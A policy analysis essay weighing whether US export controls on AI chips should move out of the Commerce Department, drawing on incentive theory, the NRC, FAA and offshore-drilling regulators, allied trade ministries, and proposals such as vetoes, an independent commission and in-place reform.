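Moving export controls out of the Commerce Department would probably help a little, mainly because the official who runs them would no longer also be responsible for selling American AI. But the President would still be in charge, and the move would disrupt licensing. Three American agencies that lost a promotional task had serious failures afterward, and several allies run their controls from trade ministries without obviously worse results. It looks more promising to publish more about the bureau's decisions and to let other departments force it to act, neither of which requires a move.

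### Why an agency neglects one of its goals

Suppose an official works 40 hours a week and has two tasks. Helping an exporter close a sale takes two hours. Checking a suspicious buyer takes eight, and one check in 20 exposes a dangerous buyer. In a week, the official can help close 20 sales or write reports on five checks, which would expose a dangerous buyer once every four weeks on average. If superiors reward visible results, the official will soon stop doing checks. The harm may take years to appear, after someone else has taken over the job.

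The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general problem in 1991. In a simple version, an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, so a person who responds only to rewards spends every hour on the task that pays more. An employer can't reward a task it can't measure, and any strong reward for the measurable task will draw effort away from the other. The employer can weaken that reward and rely on the employee's sense of duty, or give the two tasks to different people.

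In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber applied this reasoning to government agencies with several goals, such as those that manage public land. He expected them to do systematically worse on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, because success on the hard-to-measure goals brings fewer rewards (quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide*, 2008).

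Political support matters too. A company that loses a sale because of an export control knows what it lost and can hire a lobbyist, while the people the control protects usually don't know it protected them. Controls on China are a partial exception. In a 2026 survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 64 percent of Americans wanted chip policy to prioritize denying China a military advantage, and 24 percent preferred letting American firms sell abroad, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Requiring companies in friendly countries to test their models would probably have much less public support.

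The theory fits Commerce only partly. Congress gave export controls and export promotion to different people when it took controls away from the International Trade Administration in the 1980s, so only the secretary and a few senior aides still handle both. The theory also suggests that Commerce would hurry routine licenses, since sales are easy to count, but in 2025 it made exporters wait longer.

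The difficulty of measuring prevented harm may explain more about what happens inside the bureau than its place in the Commerce Department does. It is easy to count applications processed, days waited and dollars collected in fines, but hard to count the license conditions that prevented harm. The bureau would have the same problem in any other department.

### Three American agencies that lost a promotional task

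Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. For twenty years the commission had both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and judged whether the plants were safe. Critics accused it of playing down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, including those of its own experts. The oil crisis gave Congress another reason to reorganize energy policy. Congress gave research and development to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

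Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It also found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived, which is not very surprising because the NRC had inherited its regulators from the Atomic Energy Commission.

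By 2001 the NRC had had no duty to promote nuclear power for more than 25 years, but the problem had not fully gone away. Late that year, the agency let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off a safety inspection for several weeks. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the owner expense was a major reason for the delay.

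The nuclear industry complains of the opposite, that a regulator with only one goal is too cautious. People blame the NRC for an accident but rarely for a safe reactor that nobody built. In 2024 Congress told the agency to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. An export agency concerned only with security might also refuse too many licenses, since it would not be responsible for the lost sales.

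In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people aboard, Congress removed the reference to promoting aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) mandate and made safety the highest priority. But it left the FAA a duty to "encourage" civil aviation. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text also wrote that they did not mean to change the agency's organization or functions, so there is little reason to expect much from the reform.

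In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that the FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. The FAA depended on Boeing because Boeing employed the engineers. Whatever its mission, any agency that relied on AI developers to test their own models would have the same weakness.

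The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, is the closest match to an agency that licenses chip sales while the government earns a fee on them. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come at the expense of safety.

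The Interior Secretary broke up the service within 18 months, creating separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety. All three still answered to the same secretary. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated incidents and enforced the rules. The commission had also wanted a safety agency with a fixed-term director, which might have made it more independent, but Congress did not create one.

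All three reforms followed a disaster or a scandal and came with other changes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of removing promotion. Flying in the United States became much safer after 1996, but it was also becoming safer elsewhere. We also can't observe the accidents that a split prevented. The cases show that a regulator can be lenient with an industry even when it has no duty to promote it, especially if the old staff stay or the companies have most of the expertise.

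### Trade ministries abroad

America's main partners in chip controls keep licensing near trade promotion:

| Country | Who handles dual-use licenses | Connection to promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | Answers to the economics ministry, which supports German industry |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Also runs industrial policy and promotes trade |
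| Britain | Export Control Joint Unit, with officials from the trade, foreign and defense ministries | Sits in the Department for Business and Trade |
| Netherlands | A customs office, following policy set by the foreign ministry | The foreign ministry also handles foreign trade |

Germany has tried partly separating export controls from business promotion. In the 1980s a German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. After the scandal Germany tightened its laws, and in 1992 it created a specialized export control office. The office stayed under the economics ministry, and in 2001 the government merged it with the one that administered aid to business. Germany kept the tougher laws but apparently did not think export controls needed a separate office.

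In a similar scandal in the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Japan's trade ministry accepted the company's denial when allies first asked about the sale. After the facts came out in 1987, the ministry banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Japan increased the penalties for export-control violations. The same ministry later restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, so an agency that had missed a serious violation could still impose costly controls.

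Britain is the most useful comparison for anyone who hopes that diplomats or defense officials would be stricter. In the late 1980s British companies sold Iraq machine tools that could make weapons. Around the end of 1988, junior ministers from the trade, foreign and defense ministries all agreed to relax the guidelines on such sales and did not tell Parliament. The public learned much of the story only after the trial of executives from one exporter, Matrix Churchill, collapsed in 1992.

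The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, at considerable cost to the country's most valuable company. It acted under heavy American pressure, so the case is better evidence about the alliance than about Dutch institutions. The same is true of Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment.

These countries' failures owed at least as much to weak laws, false paperwork and ministers' wishes as to which ministry employed the licensing officers. Keeping licensing and export promotion in one ministry may still have hurt their controls in ways that never became public. But an agency inside Commerce issued the American chip controls of October 2022, which were stricter than anything these countries had adopted at the time.

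### The proposals for the bureau

Most of the ideas for restructuring the bureau are old. They would help with different parts of the four tests:

| Proposal | Some supporters | Tests it would improve | Tests it would leave mostly untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move controls to Defense or State | Three House Republicans, in 2022 (Defense) | Penalizing a favored firm | Skilled people, detecting breaches, steady decisions |
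| Create a single licensing agency | The Obama administration | Skilled people; detecting breaches, if files are shared | Penalizing a favored firm, steady decisions |
| Create an independent body | Nineteen senators, in 1983 | Penalizing a favored firm, steady decisions | Skilled people, detecting breaches |
| Let other departments block or force decisions | Critics of the bureau's control over listings | Penalizing a favored firm | Skilled people, detecting breaches, steady decisions |
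| Let Congress block or ban sales | Sponsors of the 2026 chip bills | Steady decisions | Skilled people, penalizing a favored firm |
| Reform the bureau where it is | Former officials and members of both parties | Skilled people; the others, depending on the reform | Protection from the President |

### A move to Defense or State

On October 28, 2022, Representatives Jim Banks, Rob Wittman and Greg Steube introduced a bill to give the bureau's licensing authority to the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that already reviews license applications. The bill said the bureau had "manifestly been unable to resolve the conflict of interest" between trade and security, as quoted by WorldECR (2022), a trade publication. It also faulted the bureau for approving nearly every application for China and for designating only 70 parties as military end users when tens of thousands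 of Chinese entities might qualify, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022).

Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. A high approval rate can mean that exporters don't apply when they expect a denial, and only three weeks earlier the bureau had imposed its toughest chip controls in years. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*, written by trade lawyers, questioned the bill from an "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" perspective. That view is too generous to the bureau, given what auditors have found since, but the article was right to ask what the move would fix.

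Moving licensing to the Defense Department would put it under a secretary without a program to sell American AI, which should make it easier to refuse a license to a favored company. But the Pentagon buys AI models from the leading American developers, so it would be judging its own suppliers. It also has a dual mandate of its own, because it helps sell American weapons abroad. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put both the technology security office and the agency that manages foreign military sales under the official in charge of buying weapons.

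The 2022 bill would also have made the transition harder than necessary. Morgan Lewis reported that it would have moved 20 percent of the relevant Commerce funding and barred the transfer of senior executives. A fifth of the bureau's 2026 budget is about $47 million. But the licensing unit held about 37 percent of the bureau's positions in fiscal 2024, so Defense would probably have had to add money. Barring the senior executives might have kept out an attitude the sponsors disliked, but it would also have excluded people who knew how the regulations worked.

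The bureau processed 30,500 applications in fiscal 2025, or about 2,500 a month. If moving licensing to another agency stopped the work for one month, the new office would start with about 2,500 applications waiting and fewer experienced people to read them. It would still lack AI testers and officers abroad.

The State Department would be better placed to negotiate with allies, because it has embassies and already licenses weapons exports. But its diplomats also have to maintain good relations with those governments. A former head of the bureau blamed State for overruling Commerce's objections to sales to Iraq. If Japan failed to enforce a testing requirement while the United States needed its help with China, State might be the department least willing to punish it.

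Some export controls are still moving to Commerce. The bureau was due to take over controls on certain gun silencers from the State Department on November 20, 2026, according to a notice collected by Newsroom America. The stated aims were to make the rules consistent with existing firearms controls and easier for industry to follow.

### Threats since the Megaspeed scandal

The Megaspeed case has revived the idea of taking export controls away from Commerce. By December 8, 2026, lawmakers had raised the possibility of stripping Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of authority over the controls, cutting the department's funds or removing him, according to Mollman. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has called for his impeachment. Some of the strongest criticism has come from Republicans, and Lutnick has replied on X, "I have nothing to hide" (Stanton, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's odds of being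 removed as Republican scrutiny intensifies*).

CBS News reported that Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had impeded dozens of investigations into suspected chip smuggling. Lutnick called the report "fake news", and his department says enforcement is at a record high. If the report is right, the investigators urgently need protection from their superiors. It would still be unclear whether to move the bureau or replace the superiors, though replacing them would be much quicker.

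Because ECRA assigns the work to the Commerce Secretary by title, a lasting transfer would probably need a new law. The President could veto it, and the White House says he still has complete confidence in Lutnick. A transfer would also leave Nvidia with its most important contact, the President. *Chris Van Hollen Threatens Commerce Department Funding Over Nvidia Scandal* (Mollman, 2026) reports that in closed-door testimony, Jensen Huang named the President and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration.

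Withholding money is easier, because the department needs Congress to fund it every year. Senator Chris Van Hollen has not said how much he would withhold, which programs he would cut, or what Commerce would have to do to get the money back. He also couldn't withhold it alone. A general cut could punish the agents for decisions made above them and would make the bureau worse on the first two tests. Congress could instead pressure the people who made those decisions by holding back part of the secretary's office budget until the department hands over its records on Megaspeed.

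### One licensing agency

President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009. In April 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates outlined a system with one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), critics had called the existing system too strict, too lax, slow or obsolete, and some had made several of these complaints.

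The administration rewrote the lists and moved many less sensitive military items from State to Commerce. It never got the single agency, which needed legislation. Different committees of Congress oversee dual-use and weapons exports, and each would have had to give something up or trust the other. Nine years after Gates' speech, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2019) still described licensing and enforcement spread over several agencies.

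A single agency could bring scarce chip and weapons experts together and might give every reviewer the same files. The main danger is that it would remove disagreement between agencies along with duplicated work. Today a reviewer at Defense can object to a Commerce decision and escalate it. In a single agency, that reviewer would answer to the official who wanted to approve the license, and outsiders might never learn of the objection.

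### An independent commission

Senators wanted an independent Office of Strategic Trade in 1983. A modern version could copy the structure of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members serving staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Such a body would be slower to trade a rule away or drop it after an election. It might also find it easier to punish an American company that the White House liked.

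The NRC's structure offers less protection than it used to. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, before the commissioner's term ended. That year the Supreme Court let the President's dismissals at several other independent agencies take effect while lawsuits over them continued.

Chip licensing is also awkward for a commission to handle, because controls on China are part of foreign policy and no president will readily let five commissioners decide what to offer Beijing. Safety conditions fit better, because whether a model gives dangerous help with biology is a technical question, similar to whether a reactor is safe. Congress could leave chip licenses with the bureau and give a commission the power to set safety tests for models and judge the results.

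Such a commission would be expensive if it resembled the NRC, which spends nearly $1 billion a year and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates. It might need far fewer inspectors, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than companies under the NRC. But it would still have to pay skilled testers, and ECRA does not allow fees for license applications, so Congress would have to permit fees or appropriate the money.

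### Vetoes for other departments

Defense, State and Energy can object to a license and appeal, but a veto would let any one of them block it. The bureau's program for approved foreign data centers already gives each of them a veto.

For ordinary licenses, a veto could stop many more sales. Suppose each of the three departments vetoed 5 percent of applications, and their choices had nothing to do with one another. The share that at least one of them blocked would be:

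1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent

At 30,500 applications a year, that would be about 4,350. The departments would often object to the same dangerous sales, so the number would be lower. Congress could also limit the veto to advanced chips or large orders.

A veto would let other departments stop the bureau from approving something, but it wouldn't let them make the bureau act. It would not have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, because the complaint in that case was that Commerce did nothing. A safety condition raises the same problem, because somebody has to start a case when a company skips a test. The other departments would need the power to force action, such as a rule that a proposed listing takes effect after 30 days unless a majority votes against it.

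In June 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, proposed a bill to speed up decisions on adding, removing or changing Entity List entries, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026). The existing regulation already sets a 30-day limit for the committee's vote, but that did not get Megaspeed listed. A new deadline will matter only if there is a consequence when Commerce misses it.

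### A larger role for Congress

Congress could also make some decisions itself. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three measures on chip exports into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A later Senate amendment included both a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips to countries of concern and mechanisms in chips to help verify whether someone had diverted them (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

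On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support, which was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Its Senate champion is Jim Banks, who in 2022 wanted to move licensing to the Pentagon. He now calls the bill "SI Overwatch", using the administration's vocabulary, and in December urged the Senate to pass it without delay.

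A ban written into law would bind the President as well as the bureau, so it would do more to keep decisions steady than a move to another department. Nvidia would also lose an opportunity to lobby Kessler or Lutnick over each sale. But the government would still have to catch violators and decide whether to punish them, and a fixed ban can quickly become outdated as chips improve.

Some members of Congress have favored letting Congress review individual sales, as it does with large arms exports. This would be a weak check. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a resolution to block an arms sale, which the President can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way.

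Neither method would suit the details of a safety condition. Congress can ban a class of chips for 18 months, but a test for dangerous abilities may need revising several times in that time. Congress would do better to write the duty to test into law and leave the choice of tests to the people who run them.

Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology industry group, argues that the government has enough authority and should use it before Congress adds new mandates. TechNet's members have an obvious interest in fewer new laws, but she is right about Megaspeed, which Commerce could have listed under its existing powers. Her argument would not hold for a compulsory test for American models, because the bureau has no clear authority to require one.

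### Reform in place

In June 2026, senators from both parties proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act, which would create technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Outside experts could help the bureau judge chips and perhaps AI tests. But if companies supplied most of the experts, the committees would also give exporters another way to influence the rules. The committees would need some members who don't work for chipmakers or AI developers.

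Others have focused on the bureau's budget. At a House hearing in May 2023, export control lawyer Kevin Wolf called for at least doubling it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Congress may come close to that for fiscal 2027. More money would help the bureau hire people and inspect buyers, but the bureau did not need hundreds of new agents to decide on Megaspeed.

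Wolf also wanted an office in Commerce to study whether export controls work. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made the same recommendation in *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy* and said the office should report regularly to Congress. This would address the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, because better evidence about the bureau's hardest goal would make success easier to reward. The office would need some independence, since a secretary would be reluctant to publish evidence that a rule they favored had failed.

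CSET also proposed a senior official at Commerce or State who would work full-time with allies on turning recommendations into controls. That would help with safety conditions on friendly countries, because the official could explain a test to the Japanese government, for example, before it became a rule. Other countries still wouldn't know whether the next president would keep the rule.

In a January 2024 report, the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued for a change of culture at the bureau. It said licensing officials "cannot see themselves as the voice of business" and should be more willing to deny licenses. It also praised the White House under both Trump and Biden for taking more control over the bureau. Two years later, more White House control led to H200 sales to China, so a reform that makes the bureau more obedient to the White House will make it stricter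 only when the President wants it to be.

The bureau could start publishing figures on its decisions at little cost and without a new law. Every quarter it could report how often it approved a license over another department's objection, how long proposed listings had been waiting and how many license conditions it had checked. Congress and allied governments could then see a pattern before a scandal exposed it. The bureau might object that even totals could reveal something about a small group of sensitive cases, but it could combine categories or delay those figures.

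To cover safety conditions, the workforce plan that Commerce has promised GAO would have to include AI model testers, whom the bureau has never employed in large numbers. Congress could see from the plan whether the bureau could hire them itself or would have to borrow them from the testing center at NIST.

A fixed term for the under secretary might also help, but only modestly. The head of the FAA has a five-year term, which Congress intended to provide some continuity between administrations. But Michael Whitaker, who took the job in October 2023, left on the day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025.
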